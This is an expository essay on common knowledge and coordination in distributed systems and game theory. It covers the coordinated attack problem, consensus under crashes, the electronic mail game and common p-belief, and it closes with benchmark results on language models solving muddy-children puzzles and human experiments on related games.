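The danger is that Alice hears of such a preference and Bob, who also survives, does not. If Alice hears of it by round f, she has time to tell him. If she first hears of it in round f + 1, the news has passed through f + 1 different agents. Each of the first f must have crashed before telling her, or she would have heard sooner. At most f agents can crash, so the last agent in the chain is still working and tells Bob as well.

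Another way to see this is that f crashes can disrupt at most f of the f + 1 rounds. At least one round is therefore what Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange*, call *clean*, meaning that all surviving agents receive the same messages from the others. After that round they have all heard of the same preferences, and later crashes cannot change that. On a true broadcast channel, where a message reaches either everybody or nobody, every round is clean, so one round is enough. The other f rounds make up for the lack of a public announcement.

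Over private links, the agents need f + 1 rounds even when nobody crashes. Halpern gives an example with f = 1 in which all the agents want to attack and every message arrives. After round 1, each knows that all of them want to attack, and therefore what the decision must be. But as far as Alice knows, Bob may have crashed after sending his message to her and before sending one to Carol. In that case, Carol would think it possible that Bob wanted to retreat and had told Alice so. Continuing this reasoning gives a chain of "Alice thinks it possible that Carol thinks it possible that..." which ends in a world where everybody wanted to retreat. So after round 1 everyone knows that they all want to attack, but this is not common knowledge until the end of round 2.

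Dwork and Moses proved in 1990 that common knowledge among the non-faulty agents is necessary and sufficient for simultaneous agreement. Alpturer and colleagues use two consequences of that line of work. First, a surviving agent can decide to attack only when it is common knowledge among the survivors that somebody preferred to attack. Second, if nobody crashes, this common knowledge does not exist before round f + 1, or round N − 1 if that is earlier. So even when nobody crashes, the number of rounds depends on how many crashes the agents must allow for.

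The condition is subtle because the agents may not know which of them are non-faulty. An agent that will crash in round 5 is still working in round 2, and researchers have disagreed about whether to count it as non-faulty at that point. Van der Meyden (2025) states in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* that the choice changes neither the problem nor the condition for solving it. Since an agent cannot be sure that it won't crash, the condition uses the conditional belief described above, "if I am non-faulty, then F". If there is at least one non-faulty agent, and all the non-faulty agents share this belief at every level, then F is true. Van der Meyden mentions the fair release of stock-market information and the control of moving parts in an aircraft as uses for simultaneous agreement.

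The possibility of even one crash is more damaging if there is no limit on how long messages can take, because the agents cannot tell a crashed agent from a slow one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic procedure can then guarantee agreement, even if the agents may decide at different times. Procedures that use random choices can still reach agreement with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes.

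With synchronized rounds, early crashes can speed up agreement. Halpern compares the crashes to chips held by an opponent who wants to delay the decision. The opponent does best to play no more than one chip per round, because after several crashes at once the survivors have fewer further crashes to allow for. Dwork and Moses call the number of rounds saved the *waste*. For each round k, they subtract k from the number of crashes that the survivors could identify by pooling what they know. The waste is the largest result, or zero if none is positive. Ten agents that must allow for three crashes decide at the end of round 4 if nobody crashes. If three of them crash in round 1 without sending anything, the waste is 3 − 1 = 2, and the other seven decide at the end of round 2.

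## What coordinated action requires

The two generals failed because agents who must all act at the same moment, or not at all, need common knowledge that they are acting. But this requirement depends on several assumptions, and groups that can drop one of them often coordinate with much less than common knowledge.

### From a guarantee to common knowledge

In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) proposes a *knowledge of preconditions principle*: an agent that must never take an action unless some condition holds can take it only when it knows the condition holds. One of his examples is a cash machine that must pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When the machine cannot reach the bank's computers, it has to turn away even Alice, who has plenty. If it paid her without knowing her balance, it would also pay a customer with an empty account, because it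 has the same information in both cases.

Now suppose a protocol guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone.

1. Whenever General A attacks, both generals are attacking. This is the guarantee.
2. "Both are attacking" is therefore a precondition of A's attack, so A knows it when he attacks. The same goes for B. Whenever they attack, then, everyone knows that they are attacking.
3. Step 2 holds in every world where they attack, not just the actual one. In every world that A now considers possible they are attacking, so in every such world both generals know it. A therefore knows that both know it, and so does B. Repeating this step gives each further level.

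Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, state this as a theorem about every correct protocol for the coordinated attack problem.

Step 1 holds only if the protocol rules out a lone attack entirely. If the protocol only makes one unlikely, A can attack while thinking that B might not, and the argument fails at this step.

Step 2 assumes that a general with the same information always does the same thing. A general who tosses a coin might attack in one situation and hold back in another that he cannot tell apart from it. Tossing a coin can make it rare for a general to attack alone, but it cannot guarantee that this never happens. If B may be holding back in one of those situations, a general who sometimes attacks there will sometimes attack alone.

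Step 3 assumes that the guarantee is common knowledge. This is reasonable for machines that all run a known program, but Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, doubts that people usually have anything like it. In his version of the argument, a rational general attacks only if he believes that the other will, and a general who attacks believes that he is attacking. If both generals meet these conditions, and commonly believe that they do, then they attack only if they commonly believe that they are attacking. But Lederman constructs models in which the generals are rational, and believe each other to be rational to any chosen finite depth, yet attack without this common belief. For instance, each may think that the other could be a fanatic who would attack at any cost, or that the other could suspect him of being one.

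Lederman's models do not contradict the theorem, because each includes a possible world in which a general attacks alone. The models show that generals can have good reason to attack without a guarantee that they will attack together. Lederman thinks it would be absurd for a general to hold back after seventeen messages on the grounds that he was not yet ready.

### Why groups coordinate anyway

Even tiny uncertainty about timing stops agents from gaining new common knowledge. People keep agreements and machines work together all the time, although this result and the theorem together seem to rule out coordinated action in any real system.

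Agents fail to attain common knowledge because they have no way to all change state at the same moment, not because it has infinitely many levels. A real machine has only finitely many internal states, and Fischer and Immerman showed in 1986 that among such machines common knowledge is equivalent to E^k (k levels of "everyone knows") for some large enough k. Fagin and colleagues point out that the agents then can't reach that finite depth either.

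One reply is to measure time in coarser units. Suppose each child needs between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what the father or another child says. The children do not hear the father in the same millisecond, but they do hear him in the same round, so his announcement becomes common knowledge when time is measured in rounds. Fagin and colleagues accept the coarser description if the task has the same outcome on both scales. The puzzle meets this condition because a child who sees s muddy foreheads can say "no" s times and "yes" from then on, and its answers will be right on either scale, provided the father waits for every answer before he asks again. If the children had to answer at exactly the same moment, the coarser description would leave out the differences in timing within a round that could make them fail.

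Another reply is to require only that the group's members act within a set time window of each other. Common knowledge within that window is enough for this, and Fagin and colleagues prove that it is also necessary. If every message arrives within a minute, General A can send the order and attack at once, and General B can attack when he gets it, at most a minute later.

This works for generals who follow orders, but it may fail when generals decide for themselves. In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) suppose that a message takes either no time or a fraction of a second, with equal probability. Each general gains 1 per second while both attack, but loses more than 1 per second while attacking alone. If B plans to attack as soon as he gets the message, A does better to wait until he is sure that B has it. But B can't tell how long ago A sent the message,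 so he then does better to wait until he is sure that A has started, which gives A a reason to wait even longer. No pair of waiting times suits them both, so neither ever attacks, however short the possible delay.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, change the definition of common knowledge instead. Their definition ties each agent's knowledge to an event that the agent notices, whereas the usual one concerns what everyone knows at the same instant. For example, when Alice sends a message, she knows that Bob will know its content when he receives it, Bob then knows that she knew this when she sent it, and so on without end. The two events can happen at different times, but in every possible history either both must happen or neither. A note sent by carrier pigeon can therefore create common knowledge in this sense even if the flight takes seven or eight hours,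 as long as pigeons always arrive.

In the main example, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each must start preparing at least an hour before. Around noon, the first general learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary to the second, who is sure to receive him within one to two hours. The generals have no accurate clocks, but both can recognise noon and sundown. In the usual sense, they don't have common knowledge of the good conditions until sundown, when it is too late to prepare. In the new sense, they gain it between the emissary's departure and his arrival, so the first general can start preparing when the emissary leaves and the second when he arrives.

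Some results for the old definition also hold for the new one. Gonczarowski and Moses prove a version of Aumann's theorem for it, and show that two agents who take turns stating their probabilities still end up agreeing when delivery times are uncertain. But the new definition does not by itself make simultaneous action possible. The generals can attack together only because both can see the sun go down. The new definition also requires guaranteed delivery. If the enemy might capture the emissary, his departure would not guarantee his arrival, and there would be no common knowledge under either definition.

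### The electronic mail game

In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to study what happens when messages can get lost and each agent weighs its own gains and losses. Lederman works through the game with specific numbers. A fair coin decides whether conditions are good or bad. When they are bad, anyone who acts loses 2. When they are good, Alice and Bob each gain 1 if both act, but one who acts alone loses 2. Anyone who doesn't act gets 0 in either case.

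Only Alice learns how the coin landed. If conditions are good, her computer sends Bob's a message. Each computer automatically acknowledges every message it receives. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Alice and Bob each see how many messages their own computer sent, then decide what to do.

- If Alice's computer sent nothing, conditions are bad, so she does not act.
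- If Bob's sent nothing, the probability that conditions are bad is 10/11. Even if Alice were certain to act when they are good, he could expect only −2 × 10/11 + 1 × 1/11 = −19/11 from acting. He does not act.
- If Alice's sent one message and got no reply, either her message got lost (probability 10/19) or Bob's reply did (9/19). In the first case Bob does not act. Even if he would act in the second, she could expect only −2 × 10/19 + 1 × 9/19 = −11/19. She does not act.
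- If Bob's sent one message, he is in the same position with respect to Alice, and so on up.

So neither ever acts, however many messages get through. This is true even after a long exchange, when both know that conditions are good, both know that they both know it, and so on for many levels.

The reason is that each agent's last message always goes unanswered. When no reply comes, the message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. The agent is therefore always less than 50% confident that its last message arrived. With these payoffs, it would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the other agent will act to act itself. Cutting the loss rate from 10% to 1% raises the agent's confidence that its message arrived only from 47.4% to 49.7%.

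In several experiments that Lederman cites on close variants of the game, however, people often act after only a few messages. He again attributes the mismatch between theory and behavior to the assumption that the players have common certainty of each other's rationality. Suppose Bob thinks it 60% likely that Alice is of a type that acts after sending a single message, even though she shouldn't, and that otherwise she acts after sending two. If Bob's computer has sent one message, he puts the probability that she will act at 15/19, or about 79%. This is more than two-thirds, so it is rational for him to act. If Alice thinks Bob may be reasoning this way, she can rationally act too. A little doubt about rationality can thus help a group coordinate, although Lederman allows that dropping some other common-knowledge assumption might have the same effect.

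### One message without acknowledgements

Without the automatic replies, Alice's computer sends one message if conditions are good. She never finds out whether it arrived, but she is 90% sure it did. If Bob acts whenever he gets the message, her expected payoff from acting is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so she acts. They succeed in 90% of the cases where conditions are good.

Allowing replies doesn't change the chance that the first message arrives, but it means Alice expects an answer. When none comes, her confidence that the message arrived falls from 90% to 47%. Bob has to allow for this when he gets her message, Alice has to allow for his doing so, and the plan fails.

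Morris and Shin explain the difference with *common p-belief*, which the game theorists Monderer and Samet applied to such games in 1989. A fact is common p-belief if all the agents give it a probability of at least p, all give a probability of at least p to their all doing so, and so on without end. If the single message arrives, it is common 0.9-belief that conditions are good. With the chain of acknowledgements, this fact is never common p-belief for p of one half or more.

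The required p depends on the payoffs. If each agent gains g when joint action succeeds and loses c when it fails, then acting is worthwhile for an agent that believes the others will act with probability at least c/(g + c).

Suppose ten agents are waiting for a broadcast that gives the time for a joint action, which succeeds only if all ten take part. Each agent has an independent 1% chance of missing the broadcast, and an agent that misses it does nothing. An agent that hears it puts the probability that all nine others heard it at 0.99^9 ≈ 0.914. If the action succeeds, each agent gains 1.

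| Cost of a failed action | Confidence needed | Confidence after hearing the broadcast | Expected gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.914 | 0.14 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.914 | −0.73 |

Acting is rational if the payoff from failure is −9, but not if it is −19. Whenever all ten agents have heard the broadcast, each is 91.4% sure that all ten have. Each is therefore at least 91.4% sure that all ten are this sure, and the same figure holds at every higher level. So a fairly reliable broadcast can make coordinated action rational, which no number of acknowledgements does in the electronic mail game.

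The result depends on the size of the group. At a penalty of 9, eleven agents could still act, but twelve could not. Here, sending the broadcast twice would help a good deal, because the message is more likely to reach everyone and no agent has to wait for a reply. If the agents miss each copy independently, each has a 0.01% chance of missing both, and an agent that hears either copy can be 99.9% sure that all the others have heard one. That is enough even at a penalty of 19.

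Morris and Shin report that in a game with finitely many players and actions, common p-belief of the payoffs can replace common knowledge of them when p is close enough to 1. This holds for any combination of actions in which each player would lose by deviating alone.

It can fail when there are infinitely many options. In one example, two generals in peacetime want to meet on a long street. They want to meet at the bar at one end if it is dry and at the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One can see the weather, and the other has a forecast that is nearly always right. Because the forecast may be wrong, each does best to choose a point slightly nearer the middle than where he expects the other to be. The other then has reason to move further in, and the meeting points for dry and wet weather drift together until they coincide. No matter how good the forecast is, the only stable plans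 are to meet in the same place in both dry and wet weather. If the two ends were the only options, a good enough forecast would let them use both.

### Trading rounds for a lower chance of disagreement

The ten agents know how likely they are to miss a message. The problem is harder when an adversary can destroy any messages he likes. In 1996 Varghese and Lynch designed a protocol for this case that uses random numbers to keep the chance of disagreement small. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyse the protocol in terms of knowledge in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026).

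Each agent starts with a vote for or against attacking. If anybody votes against, nobody may attack. If all vote in favour and every message arrives, all must attack. The agents have R rounds in which to tell each other everything they know, and then they decide. The adversary fixes the votes and the lost messages in advance, without seeing the random numbers. The protocol works as follows:

1. Before round 1, one agent picks a random whole number from 1 to R, called the *key*, and includes it in its messages.
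2. Each agent keeps track of its *information level*. It reaches level 1 when it knows everybody's vote, level 2 when it knows that all the others have reached level 1, and so on.
3. After round R, an agent attacks if it knows the key, knows that all the votes were in favour, and has a level at least as high as the key.

The final levels of any two agents differ by at most one. If Alice ends at level 7 and Bob at level 6, they disagree only if the key is 7. The adversary does not know the key, so over R rounds he has at most a 1/R chance of making them disagree. The risk is at most 10% with ten rounds and 1% with a hundred.

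Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that the levels measure depth of knowledge. An agent at level n knows that the group has mutual knowledge of the votes to depth n − 1, but does not know that this mutual knowledge reaches depth n. No finite depth guarantees the generals a coordinated attack, but each additional level lets them reduce the risk.

They also prove that no protocol can do better than 1/R in the worst case, whereas Varghese and Lynch had left open the possibility of 1/(R + 1). Suppose all the votes are in favour. If no messages arrive, an agent must not attack, since for all it knows somebody voted against. If all messages arrive, it must attack. A chain of intermediate cases connects these two, and each case looks the same as the next to one of two agents. That agent attacks with equal probability in both, and within a single case the two agents' probabilities of attacking can differ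 by no more than the permitted chance of disagreement. The probability has to rise from 0 to 1 in R such steps, so the permitted chance must be at least 1/R.

This limit applies when the agents must guard against the worst pattern of losses. If a channel loses one message in a hundred at random, and General A alone decides whether to attack, the generals can get the same 1% risk with a single unacknowledged message. The limit also drops if the agents know more about the channel. For one model in which at least one message is sure to get through in every round, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove only a much smaller lower bound, on the order of 1/3^R, which does not rule out far better protocols.

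### Knowing what rule the others follow

All these calculations assume that the agents know each other's rules. If each of the ten agents expected the others to ignore the broadcast, none would act, and each would be right not to. Even slight doubts can prevent action. Suppose the cost is 9 and each agent thinks there is a 0.2% chance that any given other agent will hear the broadcast but ignore it. Its confidence that all the others will act then falls from 0.914 to 0.897, just below the threshold.

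Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, give an example in which agreement requires common knowledge of a strategy. Alice and Bob hold the values 0 and 1, and this is common knowledge. They must agree on one value, which means that the chosen value must be common knowledge. Alice picks the smaller value, but she does not announce her choice and Bob cannot observe it. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that her choice is common knowledge if and only if her strategy is. If Bob does not know her strategy, he cannot work out what she chose. If he knows it but Alice does not know that he does, she cannot know that he has worked out her choice, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level of knowledge.

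The theorem applies to choices that nobody announces, since Alice could make her choice common knowledge by stating it publicly. Not every joint task requires common knowledge of a strategy. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and try to play cards in order. Suppose Alice sees that Bob has a 1 and Carol has a 2. Her strategy is to tell Bob if he has no 1, and otherwise to tell Carol about her 2. When she gives Carol the hint, Bob can infer that he has a 1, so one hint gets two cards played. Bob must know Alice's strategy to make this inference, and she must know that he knows it before she can safely rely on him. Sierra Miranda and Studer need no deeper levels of knowledge than these.

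Agents cannot make a rule common knowledge by communicating over an unreliable channel, so their common knowledge of it must come from another source. Halpern and Moses take two possible sources from work by Clark and Marshall. The first is being present together when something happens, as the children are when their father speaks. The second is membership in a community, which is how licensed drivers have common knowledge of what a red light means. Designers can create a similar community of machines by putting the same information into every processor before it joins the system.

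### Tasks that need less

Agents who act one after another need only a finite depth of knowledge. Suppose Alice may act only after an alarm, Bob only after Alice, and Carol only after Bob. By the knowledge of preconditions principle, Carol must know that Bob has acted, Bob must have known that Alice had, and Alice must have known about the alarm. So Carol must know that Bob knew that Alice knew about the alarm. One message from Alice to Bob and one from Bob to Carol are enough, and nobody needs an acknowledgement. If a message gets lost, the later agents do not act, but nobody acts out of turn.

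*Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) finds that ordered responses require at least nested knowledge of this kind, and simultaneous responses require at least common knowledge. Some tasks combine the two, such as when one team must act together and then a second team must do the same. According to *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (2013), these tasks require nested common knowledge. In this example, the second team needs common knowledge that the first had common knowledge of the alarm.

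Shared interests also make coordination easier. Suppose that both generals lose 9 when one attacks alone, and each gains 1 from a joint attack. Holding back is now risky too, so a general should attack if he is at least 9/19 (about 47%) sure that the other will, instead of 90% sure. Morris and Shin show that if conditions are good with probability 99%, and the generals share this prior, then under any system of messages, even one with endless acknowledgements, they have a stable plan for attacking together at least 90% of the time.

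Agents who follow a rule fixed in advance can coordinate without common p-belief. In Morris and Shin's version of the coordinated attack problem, General A has orders to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and General B has orders to attack if he has received at least one message. If 10% of messages get lost, they attack together in 90% of the cases where they should. Exchanging acknowledgements doesn't change this, because their orders do not depend on them. If A hears nothing back, he will think he is probably about to attack alone, and he would not attack if he were free to reconsider. The orders are still the best ones to give beforehand, when nobody knows which messages will get lost, provided that losses are rare enough given the stakes. Such orders would not help the ten agents when the penalty for failure is 19, because an agent that acts on the broadcast then loses 0.73 on average,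 whether or not it is following orders.

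## Whether language models can do the reasoning

Even if every child sees clearly and hears the father, the puzzle works only if every child also draws the right conclusions and the others can count on this. *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory* (Bayer and Renou, 2016) lists as a separate condition that the agents' perfect reasoning must be common knowledge, just as the opening statement must. A child who cannot follow the argument therefore affects the whole group, because its silence misleads the children who trust its reasoning and gives no useful information to those who don't.

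### A test with ten agents

Early tests suggested that language models could recite the solutions to famous puzzles but not adapt them. In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models* (2024), the Bank for International Settlements gave a model a puzzle about what other people know. The model solved it flawlessly in the wording available on the internet, but did badly when incidental details changed. *MindGames*, a 2023 test by Sileo and Lernould, suggested a similar weakness.

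Gabay and colleagues gave newer models 1,400 puzzles, each with ten agents. The puzzles use seven stories. Three are classics: the muddy children, wise men who cannot see their own hats, and islanders who do not know their own eye colour. The other four are new and involve gymnasts, hospital patients, tenants and singers. In half of the puzzles each agent sees all the others, and in the other half a random matrix determines who sees whom.

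The model plays one agent. Its prompt contains an announcement of the form "at least q are muddy", what the agent sees, and everybody's answers in earlier rounds. Gabay and colleagues ask for the agent's own state only in the first round in which the agent can deduce it, so "I don't know" is always wrong. They chose that round because in others a model could often copy the right answer from earlier rounds. With partial sight, the announcement is always "at least eight" and the question comes in round 3, the earliest round that requires reasoning about what agents have concluded from one another.

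The scores below are macro F1, the average of a model's F1 scores for "Yes" and "No". The F1 score for each answer combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when that answer is correct. A perfect model scores 1, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5.

| Model | Full sight, classic stories | Full sight, new stories | Partial sight, classic stories | Partial sight, new stories |
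|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

With partial sight, no model does much better than a coin flip, and some do worse. Always answering "Yes" would score about 0.38, and always answering "No" about 0.29. GPT-5-nano scored 0.08, lower than either, so it must have answered "I don't know" much of the time or been wrong about nearly everything.

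### Templates or hard puzzles?

Gabay and colleagues think the models mostly recognise a new story as a version of a known puzzle and apply the known solution. They call this *reduction*, as opposed to *epistemic reasoning*, which works from what each agent sees and says. The known solution doesn't help when the agents see different things.

With partial sight, three of the four models do better on the new stories than on the classics, and GPT-5 does much better. This supports the idea that a familiar story prompts a model to give the familiar answer when it no longer applies. However, the fourth model, GPT-5-nano, does better on the classics.

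The high scores with full sight are weak evidence of any kind of reasoning, because a simple rule gives the right answer to all of those questions. The answer is "Yes" until somebody has said "I know", and "No" after that. The rule works because, after an "at least" announcement, muddy agents always find out before clean ones. A model could follow it without counting anything, even in round 10.

Partial sight removes this shortcut, but it also makes the puzzle harder for an agent that reasons correctly. In one of the sample prompts, the agent sees five muddy children and one clean one, and cannot see three others or itself. The announcement was that at least eight of the ten are muddy, so at most one of those four can be clean. This leaves five possible worlds, and the agent is muddy in four of them. To choose between them, it must work out what the other nine would have said in rounds 1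 and 2 in each world. Each child's round 2 answer depends on which of the 56 worlds that fit the announcement were still possible from that child's point of view.

A model that used the right method but slipped somewhere would also score badly on such puzzles. In an earlier version of the paper, Gabay and colleagues read 100 samples of Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning at each of three levels of difficulty:

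| | Accuracy | Samples that relied on a known puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Muddy children, full sight | 97.6% | 62% |
| Gymnasts, full sight | 96.7% | 54% |
| Gymnasts, partial sight | 66.8% | 15% |

On the hardest puzzles, the model mostly stopped referring to familiar puzzles and wrote about eliminating possible worlds, which is the right method. It seems to have recognised that the template did not fit and then made mistakes in a long calculation. Gabay and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. Partial-sight puzzles with three or four agents would be a better test, because the template would still fail but the calculation would be short.

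The wording of the prompts may also have lowered the models' scores. The prompts don't specify that the other agents reason perfectly, and they allow agents to rely only on the round number, the earlier answers and what they see of the others. Read literally, this excludes the observation matrix, and an agent that doesn't know who sees whom can conclude little from anyone's silence. A model that read the prompt this way could defend the answer "I don't know", which the test counts as wrong.

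### Answering before thinking

Gabay and colleagues left five other models out of their main analysis because those models did no better than chance on the muddy children puzzle even with full sight. Always answering "Yes" would have got 55% of the answers right, while GPT-4 and Mistral Small got 52%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 48%, and OLMo 3 7B and Claude Opus 4.6 46%.

The prompt's format is a likely reason for Claude Opus 4.6's score of 46%. The prompt tells the model to write its answer first and explain its reasoning on a new line. A language model produces its text in order, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot improve it. The four models in the main analysis can avoid this problem because they reason at length before writing their visible answer. Claude Opus 4.6 can do this only if the user turns the feature on, and the paper does not report whether it was on. The score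 may therefore reflect only how well the model guesses without reasoning first.

The models with the highest scores date from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. A literature search in December 2026 found no tests of newer models on the puzzle, and no tests that gave any model a solver or a scratch memory for the list of worlds.

Access to an external program could help a language model a great deal, since a short program can carry out the elimination without mistakes. Gabay and colleagues used one to check the answers. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (2025) cites more general tools, including SMCDEL, a program that checks statements in dynamic epistemic logic, and ToM-LM, a 2024 system by Tang and Belle in which a language model hands reasoning about other minds to an external program. The model would still have to translate the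 situation into logic correctly.

Each model in the test worked alone, with a record of correct answers from the other nine agents. In a live group, those answers would come from models that make mistakes. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) outlines an experiment with live groups, in which language-model agents must talk to each other to align their beliefs and solve a task with keys and doors.

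A solver assumes that the other agents reason perfectly, so it would not help an agent judge how well they actually reason. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2026) uses a word-guessing board game to test reasoning about other agents' minds. Language models did worse than people on key measures, and worse than simple programs that compare words by similarity. The newer reasoning models did significantly worse than older models on versions of two classic psychology experiments.

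### How people do: the dirty faces game

*Behavior and Learning in the “Dirty Faces” Game* (Weber, 2001) turned the puzzle into a game played for money, and economists have tested people on it since. *Iterative Rationality in the Dirty Faces Game* (Chan, 2007) describes the rules. A computer labels each player X ("dirty") with probability 2/3 and O ("clean") otherwise. It shows each player the others' labels and announces whether there is at least one X. In each round, every player either claims to be an X or waits. The game ends when somebody makes a claim, or after as many rounds as there are players. A correct claim earns 100 points, a wrong one costs 400, and a player who never makes a claim gets nothing. A player who guesses X at the start therefore loses about 67 points on average.

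In Weber's version, a correct claim earned the same in every round. A player who already knew her label lost nothing by waiting, so her partner could not safely conclude anything from her silence. Chan removed this problem by cutting the stakes by 20% each round. He tested 90 students in Adelaide, in pairs or groups of three, over fourteen games.

The new payoffs made little difference for pairs. When one player was dirty and the other clean, 87% of choices in Weber's experiment and 86% in Chan's were logically correct. When both were dirty, 53% and 56% of second-round choices were correct. But in *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited*, Bayer and Chan (2009) found that the new payoffs brought behavior closer to the theory in groups of three. They conclude that a considerable part of the failures came from players' doubts about each other's rationality.

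At least in pairs, doubts about the other player's reasoning would have to be severe to stop a player from claiming. Suppose Alice sees that Bob is dirty, and he makes no claim in round 1, as he should have if she were clean. The puzzle's strict logic breaks down if she has any doubt about his reasoning, but with these payoffs she should claim in round 2 if she is more than 80% sure that she is dirty. She started at 2/3. Even if she thinks Bob would have missed the inference half the time, his silence raises this to (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2), which is exactly 80%. So she should claim as long as she thinks Bob is more likely than not to make a one-step deduction. In Chan's experiment, 94% of players in pairs did.

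Lin (2022) models such doubts in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*. In his model, some players choose at random, and each of the others believes everybody else reasons less deeply than she does. As the rounds pass, players learn about their own faces and how deeply the others reason. When two players are both dirty, the deeper reasoners tend to claim first, whereas perfect reasoners would both claim in round 2. The model fits Bayer and Chan's data significantly better than a version in which players do not learn about each other.

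### Playing with perfect partners

A player who sees m dirty faces needs m + 1 steps of reasoning. Two experiments used computers as partners to separate players' doubts about others' reasoning from the limits of their own. Bayer and Renou put each of 249 people in a group with three computers and repeatedly told them that the computers always gave the logically correct answer. Grehl and Tutić had 269 people in Leipzig play with both computers and other people (*Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, 2015). They also told the players that the computers would assume their human partner reasoned correctly.

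| | Partners | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, pairs | People | 94% | 62% | | |
| Chan, groups of three | People | 92% | 52% | 55% | |
| Bayer and Renou | Computers | 99% | 75% | 44% | 40% |
| Grehl and Tutić | Computers | 95% | 49% | 21% | 12% |
| Grehl and Tutić | People | 78% | 70% | 22% | 7% |

Chan's figures for two and three steps are probably too high because they also include players who were correctly waiting when another player's claim ended the game.

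Bayer and Renou conclude that people who can rely on their partners reason better than earlier studies suggested. But they compare their results with those of other studies, which used different people and payoffs. Grehl and Tutić had the same people play with computers that reason perfectly and with other people, and found no overall benefit from the computer partners. Players solved 36.6% of the games with computers and 41.9% of those with people, though the second figure excludes most games that a dirty player's visible mistake had already spoiled. This better-controlled comparison suggests that most players failed because they could not do the reasoning themselves.

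However, Bayer and Renou's participants did better when they played the same puzzles a second time, even without being told whether their first answers were right. They also did almost as well on puzzles that took four steps of reasoning as on those that took three, which suggests that people who understand the argument well enough for three steps can usually extend it.

Silence may be harder to interpret than an announcement. In Grehl and Tutić's games with computers, players who needed three steps were right 32% of the time if they were clean and 11% if they were dirty. A clean player hears the dirty ones announce their state and has to work out how they knew, while a dirty player has to notice that the others have announced nothing and work out why. Bayer and Renou found no significant difference of this kind among participants who played only once.

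The lie by omission described earlier also occurred in the games between people. In 24 cases, the only dirty player said "I don't know" in round 1, although she could see that everybody else was clean. Grehl and Tutić think that these players did it for fun, since almost all of them announced a round later that they were dirty. Of their 92 partners, 71 reasoned correctly from the false answer and so wrongly announced that they were dirty too.

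The best models of 2025 did far better than most people on the standard puzzle, with full sight and two or more steps. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they were asked only when an answer was available, whereas people had to recognise the right round themselves.

### Meeting in the canteen

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested whether people notice when common knowledge is missing. In their game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time, and they cannot communicate. If both arrive before 9:00, they would like to meet in the canteen. Otherwise, both should go to their offices.

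A player who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00, which is too late for the canteen. A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are early enough, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and not know that. Arriving ten minutes earlier adds one level of knowledge, but no arrival time produces common knowledge. The only plan that never separates the two is for both to always go to their offices. If one player would go to the canteen at 8:30, the colleague must be willing to go at 8:40, so the first player must be willing to go at 8:50, and the colleague at 9:00, which is too late.

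Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 people online to play up to ten rounds in pairs, each with a $10 bonus at stake. Players also stated how certain they were that their colleague would make the same choice. A player who stated the highest certainty lost 1 cent if both went to the canteen, 2 cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 if they chose different places. Another 122 students in Denmark played up to 30 rounds without real money.

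Two players who always went to their offices would each have kept $9.80. The online players kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with money left. Across all three groups, about 90% of players went to the canteen at 8:40 and about half at 8:50. When one of the pair arrived at 8:50, the two players chose different places almost half the time. Players did not move towards the safe plan with experience, despite heavy losses.

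Afterwards, Bolander and colleagues asked what time the two players could have agreed beforehand was safe for going to the canteen. Fewer than 4% correctly answered that there was no such time. If they arrived at 8:10, 89% said, it would be common knowledge that both were early enough, though some may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

The answers about a safe time are better evidence of faulty reasoning than the choices in the game, because a player's best choice depends on what the colleague will do. For example, if a player arrives at 8:40, the colleague is equally likely to have arrived at 8:30, when nearly everyone goes to the canteen, or at 8:50, when about half do, so the colleague will be in the canteen about three times out of four. A perfect reasoner who knew this would go there too, but one who assumed the colleague also reasoned perfectly might go to the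 office, and would then usually lose most of the bonus.

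## What the shared channels of AI agents provide

A program assembles the text that each language-model agent gets as input, calls the model, and carries out the action the model chooses. It could therefore put an announcement in front of every agent and hold back all their actions until it had done so. To do the work of the father's announcement, a channel must provide five things:

- **Same content.** All the agents get the same message.
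- **Certain delivery.** The message cannot get lost.
- **Delivery before action.** No agent acts until all of them have the message.
- **Common knowledge of these guarantees.** It is common knowledge that the channel meets the first three conditions.
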